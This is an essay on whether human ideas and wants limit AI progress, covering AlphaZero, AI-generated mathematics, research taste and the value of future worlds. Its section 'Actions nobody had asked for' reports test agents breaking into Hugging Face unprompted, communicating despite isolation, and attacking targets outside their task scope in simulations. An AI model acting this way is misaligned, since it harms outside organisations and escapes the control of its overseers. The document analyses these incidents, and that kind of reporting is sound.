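### Chess ideas that people could learn

AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. It became much stronger than any person, so it may have learned chess ideas that people lacked. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; journal version 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract some of these ideas and teach them to grandmasters.

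They looked for the ideas in three stages:

1. They compared the activity inside AlphaZero's network on lines of play that it chose with the activity on lines that it considered and rejected. A pattern that reliably told the two apart was a candidate concept.
2. They found positions that illustrated each candidate and trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on them. If the weaker version did not learn to choose the right moves, they dropped the candidate.
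3. They also dropped candidates that patterns from human games could largely account for.

Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in them, and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions. Schut and colleagues concluded that AlphaZero may have knowledge that people don't yet have but can learn.

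The sample was only four players. If the teaching had no effect and each player was equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would still improve in 1 case out of 16. All four were taught, so there was no untaught group to show how much practice alone would help.

The second stage removed concepts that a weaker player could not learn, so the study shows at most that some of AlphaZero's ideas are teachable. The discarded concepts might include ideas that no human could follow, or they might be noise. Because the grandmasters learned from examples, they may also have come to recognise the right kind of move without being able to say what made it right.

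Still, this slightly supports Hanson's side of his argument with Vinge. Experts can learn ideas from a program that plays far better than any person, at least in a game that people have studied for centuries.

### Whether human judges cap what machines learn

AlphaGo and AlphaZero learned from who won their games. Many language models learn first from human writing and then from ratings that people give to their answers. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, predicted that a new generation of agents would become superhuman by learning mainly from experience. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* traces the essay to a shorter one from 2019, in which Sutton argued that the biggest advances in AI came from machines with a lot of computing power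 and little built-in human knowledge.

They argue that a system trained on human ratings cannot discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate, because people usually judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. If a strategy is better than it looks, the raters mark it down and the system learns to avoid it.

Suppose a system suggests two ways of growing wheat. Experts score the first 8 out of 10 and the second 3, but the first would yield 5 tonnes a hectare and the second 7. Training the system on the experts' scores would teach it to keep recommending the first way, while training it on the harvest would teach it to recommend the second.

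Silver and Sutton also worried about imitation. A system that had learned to copy human reasoning from several thousand years ago might attribute the weather to spirits, and more copying would never lead it to modern physics. To get there, it would have to test its ideas against the world.

This cap depends on what people can recognise, so it is looser than a limit set by what they can imagine. It is also less firm than Silver and Sutton suggest. Suppose each of 101 raters independently has a 60% chance of preferring the better of two answers. A majority will prefer it about 98% of the time, so a system trained on their combined ratings could judge answers better than any one of them. But if a shared prejudice lowers each rater's chance to 40%, the majority will prefer the better answer only about 2% of the time. Go players voting on move 37 might have rejected it because of such a prejudice.

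In 2017 DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and used no human games, had won 100 games to 0 against the version that played Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero also had other improvements, so for a fairer comparison DeepMind trained a network of the same kind on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves but worse at winning.

Few things that people want can be scored as clearly as a game. Silver and Sutton proposed using measurements from the world, such as heart rate or exam results, and letting the user help decide which ones count. But some outcomes take decades to measure, so by Wei's verifier's law they should be hard to train for. A measurement can also be a poor substitute for the aim, as points were in the boat race. A passage in *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem* suggests that developers can mostly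 deal with such problems within the range of actions a system has experienced, and that training fails only in more extreme cases. This is not very reassuring if the training is meant to go beyond what anyone has tried.

Human judgment can limit what a machine achieves, but only while people train the machine on that judgment. People can remove this limit by letting the machine learn from results, though they would still have to choose which results to reward.

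### Problems that Erdős left open

Mathematics suits this kind of learning because a computer can check some proofs. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a website that lists 1,217 problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996. In August 2026, 652 of them were still open. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents a test for AI systems made up of 68 conjectures, which Bloom chose as the most interesting and apparently difficult.

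A system had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A separate program then checked that the system had settled the exact conjecture and added no assumptions. Each system had one attempt at each conjecture and could spend up to $300 and 72 hours on it.

The research organisation Epoch AI ran the test on five models. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled 2 of the 68 conjectures. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, settled none.

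Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, most with larger budgets, and it settled three more conjectures. It disproved one conjecture in all six attempts but proved two others in only one of three attempts each, so luck played some part. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each. All the attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per conjecture settled.

These results are more informative than most claims about AI and mathematics because they include the failures. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce their successes but not their failures. Tao also pointed out that outsiders don't know how much the attempts cost or how much human mathematicians helped. In this test nobody helped the models, and Epoch AI published the results for all 68 conjectures.

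The scores may understate mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can take more work than finding it. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved another of Erdős's conjectures, about how often points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on.

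By 29 October, 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved, with or without AI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a mass release by OpenAI that month. Solutions in this count did not have to meet the $300 limit, so the rise from 2 to 17 does not measure how much AI improved in two months.

Erdős posed most of these problems and popularised the rest, and Bloom selected them. Neither knew the answers, or even whether the conjectures were true. GPT-6 Astra found the solutions, drawing on 476,000 mathematics papers, and another program checked them but could not determine whether a proof contained a new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom note that a small, overlooked change to an existing method may solve even a famous problem, and that experts may need time to distinguish such a change from a new idea. A machine could therefore solve a problem that people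 had failed to solve for decades by using ideas not very far from those they already had.

### Hundreds of results at once

OpenAI had been publishing mathematical results all year, including ten in August, which it described in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts about 372 problems, nearly all the work of an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%.

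The most famous result concerns the Riemann zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are spread out. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the function's zeros, the complex numbers where it equals zero, all have a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from some that are easy to find. Nobody has proved this. Mathematicians knew that the real part must be less than 1, but could not rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. OpenAI's proof rules out any zero with a real part above 7/8.

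This is still far from Riemann's conjecture. Mathematicians have a formula that predicts how many primes there are below any number x. The new result implies that the formula's error is at most about x^(7/8), while Riemann's conjecture, if true, would lower that limit to about x^(1/2). For x = 10^24, below which there are about 1.8 × 10^22 primes, these limits are roughly 10^21 and 10^12.

The number theorist Frank Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues quote, called it an intermediate result that "no one ever imagined would be proved" without proving the full Riemann hypothesis. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' first responses, Tim Santens says he had thought of such a result as complete science fiction. Both had a clear idea of the statement but had not expected anyone to prove it.

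Some of the methods were surprising too. One open question was whether any algorithm can tell, for every equation of a certain kind, if it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had answered the same question for whole numbers in 1970. Extending that answer to fractions seemed to require a particular way of defining the whole numbers, which nobody could find. Leech and colleagues explain that the model's proof does not need that definition. But the proof depends on two other new results that nobody had confirmed when they wrote.

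At least some of the ideas the model used came from people. Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts that a favourite trick of his is to replace one kind of geometrical object with another. The trick, and two papers that developed it, appeared in the model's solutions to two problems that he thought could not be further apart. He had not seen that the trick would work on them, and he was stunned.

The model succeeded on a small share of its problems. OpenAI gave it about 4,000, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each of the 372 counts as one problem, the model made publishable progress on about 9% of the 4,000 and, by OpenAI's account, fully solved about 6%.

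### Who had asked the questions

People had posed many of the best-known problems long before. Riemann's conjecture was 167 years old, and group theorists who read the list recognised most of the major open problems in their field. For these problems, the machine provided a way to reach a goal that people had already stated.

OpenAI chose some of the goals mainly to compete with a rival, a motive that would not have surprised Russell. In September it had published a solution to one case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a prize of $1 million. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI turned its model on these problems, at a cost of millions of dollars, only after hearing that Anthropic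 had solved at least one of them.

According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), several mathematicians suspected that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had come up with some of the other questions in the October release, because they were very specific or went against what experts believed. *Scientific American* asked OpenAI about this and got no answer.

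If they are right, a machine has begun to supply some of the goals as well as the means. These would still be small goals within a larger one that people had chosen, which was to make progress in mathematics. But the claim that people must first imagine a question would be false for those results.

Some mathematicians think that choosing questions is the more important job. Nicholas Williams told Proofs and Prompts that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures should be. Henry Wilton said that open problems have the value that the mathematical community has given them. A machine can generate unlimited true statements, but nearly all would bore everyone, so somebody or something has to judge which ones matter. Wilton's point does not show that only people could make that judgment, though a machine that learned its taste from mathematicians might share their blind spots.

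### Checking proofs and understanding them

Some of the new results were incorrect. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) adds that OpenAI revised 14 more.

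About 42% of the main results, including the one about the zeta function, came with proofs in Lean, and Infobae still gave that figure in late November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he thought some of the unchecked proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

News reports disagree about whether independent experts had approved the work. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says that an advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the results, while International Business Times says the group had not endorsed them. The group's own statement fits the second report better. According to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, the group called the release the beginning of the process of human understanding,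 not its completion.

Even when a proof is written in Lean, people still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly writes that some even number is. Since 4 = 2 + 2 proves the second statement, Lean would correctly accept it, but Goldbach's conjecture would remain open. When Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October, nobody had confirmed that all the formal statements in the release matched the original problems.

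The Navier–Stokes solution raised a related difficulty, because people could have good reason to believe the result while misunderstanding why it is true. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues then showed that the formal proof, written in Lean, does not correspond to the proof in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean proof does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

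Who found the method is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the same problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied it.

Many of the October papers are hard to read even when they are right. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Wilton expected to need months to go through all the proofs he cared about. The zeta paper was easier to read partly because people had edited it, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. It was also one of the exceptions to OpenAI's usual procedure, which took an average of about three hours of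 computing per result on its ChatGPT Pro service.

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results and published two of them. It withheld the third, a 1,147-page proof concerning the Yang–Mills theory in physics, because a committee of five physicists wanted to be convinced that it was correct before releasing it. Hindustan Times reports that nobody else can yet judge how seriously to take the proof.

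None of this amounts to Vinge's wall. The papers may be badly written rather than too deep for people, and mathematicians may understand them after a few months of work or with a better explanation. But once a computer has confirmed that a result is correct, mathematicians can build on it without understanding the proof, so people's slowness to understand does not have to slow the machines, at least in mathematics.

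### A disputed enzyme

Biology has no equivalent of Lean, and when people and a machine work on a discovery together, it is often hard to tell afterwards what each contributed. On 23 September 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic said its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. (Enzymes are molecules, mostly proteins, that speed up chemical reactions in living things.) *The New York Times* then reported that researchers in Copenhagen said they had studied the system for four years and shared their findings with Claude.

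If the Copenhagen group is right, people had chosen the question and found at least part of the answer before Claude contributed. Claude may still have added something important. The dispute is mostly about credit, and both sides could accept that the enzymes do what Anthropic says they do. But the public statements do not settle what Claude added to four years of human work, so they do not show that people could not have imagined the discovery.

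When a language model produces a good idea, outsiders often cannot tell where the idea came from, because the model was trained on an enormous amount of human writing and users may give it unpublished information. This was less of a problem in the chess study, since AlphaZero was trained without any human games.

### Actions nobody had asked for

The same ability to find unexpected methods can lead a machine to do things its makers would have forbidden. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, although OpenAI had not asked them to.

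METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported independently in August that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The apparent motive was mainly to find out how the test would score them. METR did not think they were primarily trying to steal the answers.

OpenAI had set the goal by giving the agents tasks and a score. The agents found the means, which included a smaller goal that nobody had given them. Samuel would have called this smaller goal one of the programmer's subsidiary intentions. The agents would have had no reason to pursue the score without the test that people had built, but nobody at OpenAI had written a rule that led from a test to an attack on another company. OpenAI intended the attack only if "intended" means no more than "started the process that caused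 it".

About 500 of the agents did not join in, so the behaviour was not an automatic result of the task. People isolate agents during tests because they have thought of what the agents might do otherwise, so the behaviour was not beyond human imagination either. The case is evidence against the premise that machines do only what someone intends, but it does not support the idea that they do things no human could conceive of.

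Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April, and said that people had misconfigured the tests. If testers mistakenly connect a model to a real system and it attacks that system, it may be doing roughly what they asked, but to the wrong target. Such a case is closer to Wiener's bottle factory than to a machine with plans of its own.

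The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, measured how often a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra would go beyond its instructions in a fully simulated setting, with OpenAI's safeguards against computer attacks switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside the scope of its task. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs.

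These rates come from one simulation and would be different in others. They are weak evidence about the version that OpenAI released, which has the safeguards. But even the lower rate matters when a company runs a model many times. If the runs were independent, ten runs of the earlier model would have about a 48% chance of producing at least one such attack, and ten runs of GPT-6 Astra would have about a 97% chance.

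Two models are also too few to show that more capable systems generally stray further from their instructions. The next model might stray less if its makers train it well.

A superintelligence could differ from these agents in the ways that matter most. The agents were all working on tasks that people had given them, so their behaviour is not evidence that a machine would adopt final goals of its own. They left a record that METR could read and largely understand, whereas a superintelligence might leave one that nobody could follow, or none. It might also do exactly what people wanted, which today's incidents would not have indicated.

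Even when people could understand what agents had done, they understood it late, which is the kind of delay that worried Wiener. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

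## Whether knowing what to want is becoming the main limit, 2024 to 2026

As machines get better at finding ways to reach a goal, choosing the goal becomes a larger share of the work left to people. Some people now argue that this choice will be the main difficulty. They worry that people often don't know what they want, or can't say it clearly enough for a machine to deliver it. Unlike the desire limit, their claim could hold even if human wants change.

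### The idea guys

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman recalled that technical people in start-ups used to make fun of "the idea guys", who had an idea and needed a team to build it. He predicted that these people would soon do well, because AI would do the building. He was still saying so in September 2026. Axios' *Altman sees revenge of "idea guy"* (2026) gives one of his examples, a man who used GPT-5.6 to write software for one task in a tiny niche of one industry and sold it to 50 customers for about $500 a month.

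Those sales bring in $300,000 a year. Altman said that paying software engineers to write the program would have cost millions. At $3 million, the man would have needed ten years to recover the cost. If AI cut the cost to $10,000, he would need less than two weeks. Engineers could have built the program before, and someone may well have thought of it, but it wasn't worth the money. When software gets this cheap to build, having the idea becomes a larger part of the job.

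This is a single anecdote, though, and Altman sells the product he is praising. Axios replied that most people are "doers, not dreamers", and that AI makes a big difference only to the very small percentage who have ideas and can act on them. Americans formed over 3 million new businesses in the first half of 2026, the most in any first half since 2005, but AI can't have started this boom, which began during the COVID pandemic, before ChatGPT existed.

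Altman also seems to contradict himself in his essay. He says good ideas are the limit, but predicts that ideas will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He could mean that machines will produce plenty of ideas and people will struggle to tell which ones are worth pursuing, in which case judgment about what to want would be scarce.

### The work of wanting

In *The Art of Wanting*, the computer scientist David Bau (2026) centred his argument on that judgment. He compared AI to the Jacquard loom of the early 1800s. Weaving patterned cloth had taken two people, a skilled weaver and a boy who raised the threads by hand. The new loom followed instructions on punch cards, so it didn't need the boy, and steam-powered looms later replaced the weaver. Those jobs never came back, but punch cards eventually led to software, and millions of people now earn a living writing instructions for machines.

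Bau expects AI to take over most intellectual work in the same way, and he thinks the new work will be "the work of wanting". In his view, wanting something well involves three tasks:

- People have to understand what their choice implies. A four-year-old who eats a whole bag of candy wants the taste but not the stomachache.
- They have to specify the choice. Someone who asks only for the cheapest way to get from Boston to Los Angeles by tomorrow might, if a machine took the request literally, travel in pieces by overnight parcel.
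- They have to recognise whether they got what they had in mind, and try again if they didn't.

Bau found that when AI wrote his programs, he could manage about twenty times as much complexity with the same effort. At that ratio, someone who used to check ten decisions in an hour, spending six minutes on each, would have 200 to check in the same hour, with 18 seconds for each. Bau concludes that people can no longer understand and specify everything in advance, so they must keep watching for problems.

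This is plausible, and it fits the experience of mathematicians who expect to spend months reading proofs that a model produced in hours. But machines can help with all three tasks by tracing consequences, asking what a person meant and comparing the result with the request. Bau accepts that AI can work out implications that people would miss, but he says people still need to know what the AI knows. If he is right, the limit would depend largely on how fast people can learn.

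Bau argues that AI cannot decide for people what to want, however capable it becomes, because it lacks what he calls normative authority. People have this authority because they suffer, die and leave a world to their children. A houseplant grows towards the sun, but nobody consults it about urban planning, because its wants don't count. Bau thinks the same will be true of AI.

Andy Jones, who works at Anthropic, replied that he was a plant growing towards the sun. He didn't notice any rich inner process of wanting in himself and suspected that something much simpler could produce the same behaviour. Bau answered that his argument was about having something to lose and did not depend on inner experience. Another commenter, Andy Trattner, objected that a programmer could easily give a machine something to lose by making its survival depend on a bank account.

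That objection is hard for Bau to answer. He could say that a program that shuts down when its money runs out has not been harmed, but the obvious reason is that the program feels nothing, and he had told Jones that feelings were not the point.

Even if Bau is right about whose wants should count, those wants may not determine what happens. A bookkeeper may be able to empty the company's bank account without having the authority to do it, and OpenAI's agents likewise had no authority to attack Hugging Face.

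### Five other limits

Altman and Bau expect ideas or wants to be scarce when intelligence is cheap. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had given a longer list of possible bottlenecks in October 2024. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, imagined millions of copies of an AI system that was smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and worked 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. More pilots don't help an air force that has run out of planes, so he asked what such a system would run out of. He listed five factors:

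- *The speed of the outside world.* Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments can't begin until earlier ones have finished.
- *The need for data.* Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- *Intrinsic complexity.* Some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can today.
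- *Constraints from humans.* Laws, clinical trial requirements, governments and people's habits all slow things down, and an AI with good values would not break laws or hurt people to go faster.
- *Physical laws.* Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Intelligence helps little in forecasting chaotic systems because small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast grows tenfold each day, measuring the starting conditions a million times more accurately extends the forecast by only six days.

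Amodei expected intelligence to find ways around most of these limits over time. It might replace slow animal experiments with faster laboratory methods, help build a bigger particle accelerator, or improve the clinical trial system. The limits might never disappear completely, and he thought those set by physical laws would not weaken at all.

His list leaves out a shortage of ideas, since his imagined AI would supply them. But he thinks biology is short of ideas now. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and that these discoveries together drive more than half of all progress in the field. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He thinks such discoveries could happen at least ten times as often if biology had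 a much larger number of talented researchers.

CRISPR is a good example of imagination holding technology back, although scientists also spent some of those years working out what the system did in bacteria. If Amodei is right that a more intelligent researcher would have seen its use sooner, machines could remove this limit even if people became no more imaginative.

Human desires appear in Amodei's list mainly under "constraints from humans". For example, people insist on long drug trials because they want safe medicines, but the trials delay other things they want. In Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen argued that human imperfections and existing institutions and laws would slow progress more than Amodei expects. Their disagreement is partly about politics, so better measurements of AI won't settle it.

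A reader in the discussion thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* complained that Amodei pictures machines that resemble the best humans but work faster, and gives no reason why progress should stop there. His essay does say that AI would probably keep getting smarter, but he expected the extra intelligence to matter less and less because the other factors would still limit progress.

### Who chooses what to research

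AI companies are a good source of evidence on who chooses the aims, because their researchers use the newest models constantly. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. But people still set the research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to release systems. Over half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

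OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because plans are short. If a 300-word plan leads to 30,000 words of code, planning is about 1% of the output, even if agents do all the planning. OpenAI's direct statement that people set the priorities is more useful, though the company had an obvious reason to reassure the public, since its agents had attacked another company less than two months earlier.

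Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes how the company's employees take on more open-ended work as they gain experience. New employees fix faults that others point out. Later they receive a goal and design their own approach, and the most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. Claude often did well at the first two kinds of work, but its judgment about goals still had large gaps.

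One test used 129 moments when an Anthropic researcher had taken an investigation in an unhelpful direction. Models saw only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. It preferred the suggestion of the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and that of the best model of April 2026 64% of the time.

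Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher's choice could have been better, so the test doesn't show that the model usually chooses better than people. With 129 cases, chance alone could easily shift either figure by several points. Even a perfect score would show only that the model can choose the next step in an investigation someone else decided to carry out.

In another experiment, Claude-powered agents studied whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The aim was to close the gap between how well the weak model did alone and how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of this gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% of it after 800 hours of combined work.

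The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to the larger models that Anthropic uses in its products.

In September, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that "leads" means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that to reach the top level of Anthropic's scale, an AI system would also have to identify the problem itself. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached that level.

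Researchers have also asked AI systems for research ideas. In 2024 Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford University compared ideas from a language model with ideas from experts in the same field. Expert reviewers, who didn't know where each idea came from, rated the model's ideas as more novel. In a 2025 follow-up, 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out one of the ideas. Scores for the model's ideas then fell much further than those for the experts' ideas, and the model's lead disappeared.

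The model in those studies is old, and newer ones may do better. But the studies illustrate the third of Bau's tasks, since even experts had trouble recognising which ideas were good until someone tried them. The researchers who ran the studies also chose the topics. Some people suspect that OpenAI's model came up with some of the questions in the company's October release of mathematics. OpenAI has not confirmed this, but it is probably the best sign so far that a machine has chosen its own questions.

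People were still choosing the large aims in 2026, at least by the companies' own accounts. Anthropic suggests, however, that "research taste" could be one more ability that AI systems lack for a while and then acquire. If a machine can predict which line of research is most likely to cure a disease, people will have little reason to make that choice themselves. But whether to spend the money on that disease or on a telescope depends on what people care about, and a machine could have every relevant fact without settling it.

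### What would still be worth doing

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would do all day if all went well and machines became better than them at nearly everything, including choosing research questions. He calls this condition "post-instrumentality", meaning that nobody would need human effort for any practical purpose. In a review, the philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) contrasts this with shallower utopias, in which people no longer have to work and nothing is scarce. Someone who retires today may still jog to stay healthy, but in Bostrom's world a machine could keep them healthy without it.

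Bostrom also thinks that people at technological maturity could reshape human nature completely. Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024) quotes one of his examples, an "exoskin" of sensors too thin to feel. If someone touched a hot plate, the exoskin would make their muscles pull the hand away without their feeling pain. People would then have to decide whether they wanted pain for any other reason, a question that hardly arises while pain protects them from injury.

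*New Book Summary* lists several answers that Bostrom considers. People could simply enjoy themselves, do things such as art and games for their own sake, or set themselves artificial goals, as they do in sport. They might also have some tasks that nobody else could do for them.

Tasks that nobody else can do are the most important for the question of limits. One example in The Independent is a child's drawing for their parents. A machine could make a better drawing, but the parents want one that their child made, so better technology can't satisfy them without the child. Human preference sets a real limit here, which belongs with what Trammell calls "the human touch".

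Sport and games work in a similar way. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* points out that interest in chess has grown since Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Amodei says most people aren't the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind. He can spend a day trying to get faster at cycling up a mountain without caring that someone else is much faster. Altman expects people to keep valuing what others do, because they are "hard-wired to care about other people" and don't care much about machines.

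But there may be fewer such tasks than people expect. The Economist reports that Bostrom doubts even parenting would remain something only humans do. People in Bostrom's world could also edit away their preference for human work. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* says it is a fantasy that people could rule such a world and keep their old biology and desires, because they would want to change. Some surely would, but others might refuse because, as L. A. Paul argued, they could not know beforehand what the new life would be like.

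### How much good a future could contain

Even a world in which people get whatever they ask for might be much worse than it could have been. The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, argues that this possibility deserves about as much attention as the danger of human extinction. He uses a simple formula:

expected value = S × F

S is the chance that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value, such as extinction, this century. F is how good the future would be on average if humanity avoids that loss, as a share of the best future that people could realistically reach. MacAskill puts S above 80% and F below 10%. If S were 80% and F were 10%, the expected value of the future would be 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the best.

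If people removed every threat to survival, S would rise to 100% and the expected value to 10%, a gain of 2 points. If they instead made any surviving future the best possible, F would rise to 100% and the expected value to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would add as much expected value as removing every threat to survival.

The comparison depends heavily on the estimate of F. If F were 90% and S still 80%, removing the threats would gain 18 points, while perfecting the future would gain only 8. MacAskill also admits that improving the long-run future may be much harder than preventing disasters, which he considers the strongest argument against his view.

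In these essays, a future is worth 10% of the best if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction. Someone who values an ordinary good future at 10% should therefore prefer an 11% chance of the best future and an 89% chance of extinction to the certainty of the ordinary good one. Most people would be horrified by that choice. They may be wrong about how good the best future could be, but their reaction is also a reason to doubt the 10% figure.

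### Why the target might be narrow

MacAskill's low estimate of F comes from an argument he developed with Fin Moorhouse in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025). They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live in peace, do nearly anything they like and share a restored Earth with animals that hardly suffer. They argue that even this world could miss most of what was possible.

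A future world might have far too few people, if more happy lives make the world better. It might contain huge numbers of digital minds that people wrongly treat as ordinary software. People might also be wrong about what makes a life go well. If only pleasant experience matters, a world of art and achievement could waste resources that might have supported far more pleasure. A world full of blissful machines could be nearly worthless if knowledge and friendship matter too. In any of these cases, the people living there might be content and never notice the mistake.

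Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be more like the product of several factors than their sum. Suppose there are five factors, each scored from 0 to 1. If four score 1 and the last scores 0.05, their average is 0.81 but their product is only 0.05. If value is a product, then one bad mistake can ruin a future that would seem rather good if the factors were averaged.

In their toy model, each score is random, independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03. A future better than 75% of the others is worth 0.034, and one better than 99.9% is worth 0.48. So a future in the top quarter may have only 7% of the value of an exceptionally good one. Only about 1.5% of futures are worth at least half as much as the exceptionally good one.

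The result depends on the factors being independent. Suppose instead that all five factors always have the same score, because a wise society tends to get everything right and a foolish one gets everything wrong. The average future is then worth 0.17, about five times as much as before, and about 13% of futures are at least half as valuable as a future better than 99.9% of the others. The truth is probably between these two cases, since people who think carefully about digital minds may also think carefully about animals, but they could still be wrong about both.

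The model also leaves out futures worse than extinction, because no score can fall below 0. Its results depend on how many factors someone chooses to include. With 20 independent factors, the average future would be worth about one millionth. The model illustrates well how one mistake could matter enormously, but it can't show how likely such mistakes are.

Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore argue more generally from how value grows with resources. If value grows in proportion to resources without limit, a civilisation that stays in the Milky Way can achieve only about one 20-billionth of what is possible, because it could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies. Many people would reply that value has a ceiling and that a happy solar system is already close to it.

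The reply works only for some kinds of ceiling. A ceiling on the value of the whole universe doesn't help much, because the universe is so large that humanity's contribution would hardly bring it closer to the ceiling. Each extra galaxy would therefore still count for about as much as the one before.

A ceiling on what humanity itself contributes is more promising, but its effect depends on how good and bad things are combined. Suppose x units of either have a weight of x/(1 + x), which can never exceed 1, and a future contains 1,000 units of good and 1 unit of bad. If people weigh the two separately, the good adds 0.999 and the bad subtracts 0.5, so a tiny proportion of bad things removes about half the future's value. If they subtract the bad from the good first, 999 units remain and the future is worth 0.999, almost the same as if it contained nothing bad.

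Moorhouse and MacAskill find the first method more natural and think the second faces serious problems. They conclude that nearly every plausible moral view makes the target narrow. But someone could reasonably decide instead that the formulas for adding up value are wrong, if they are more confident that the common-sense utopia would be wonderful than they are in any formula.

Describing a future as a tiny fraction of the best can also make it sound bleak. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a reply on behalf of the essays warns against this "missing mood". A future could have one hundred-thousandth of the best possible value and still be far happier than the world today.

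If the target is narrow, human wants could limit how good the future is without limiting what technology can do. People who were already satisfied would have no reason to look for anything better. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people might even engineer themselves or their children to be satisfied with a future that is mediocre compared with what they could have had.

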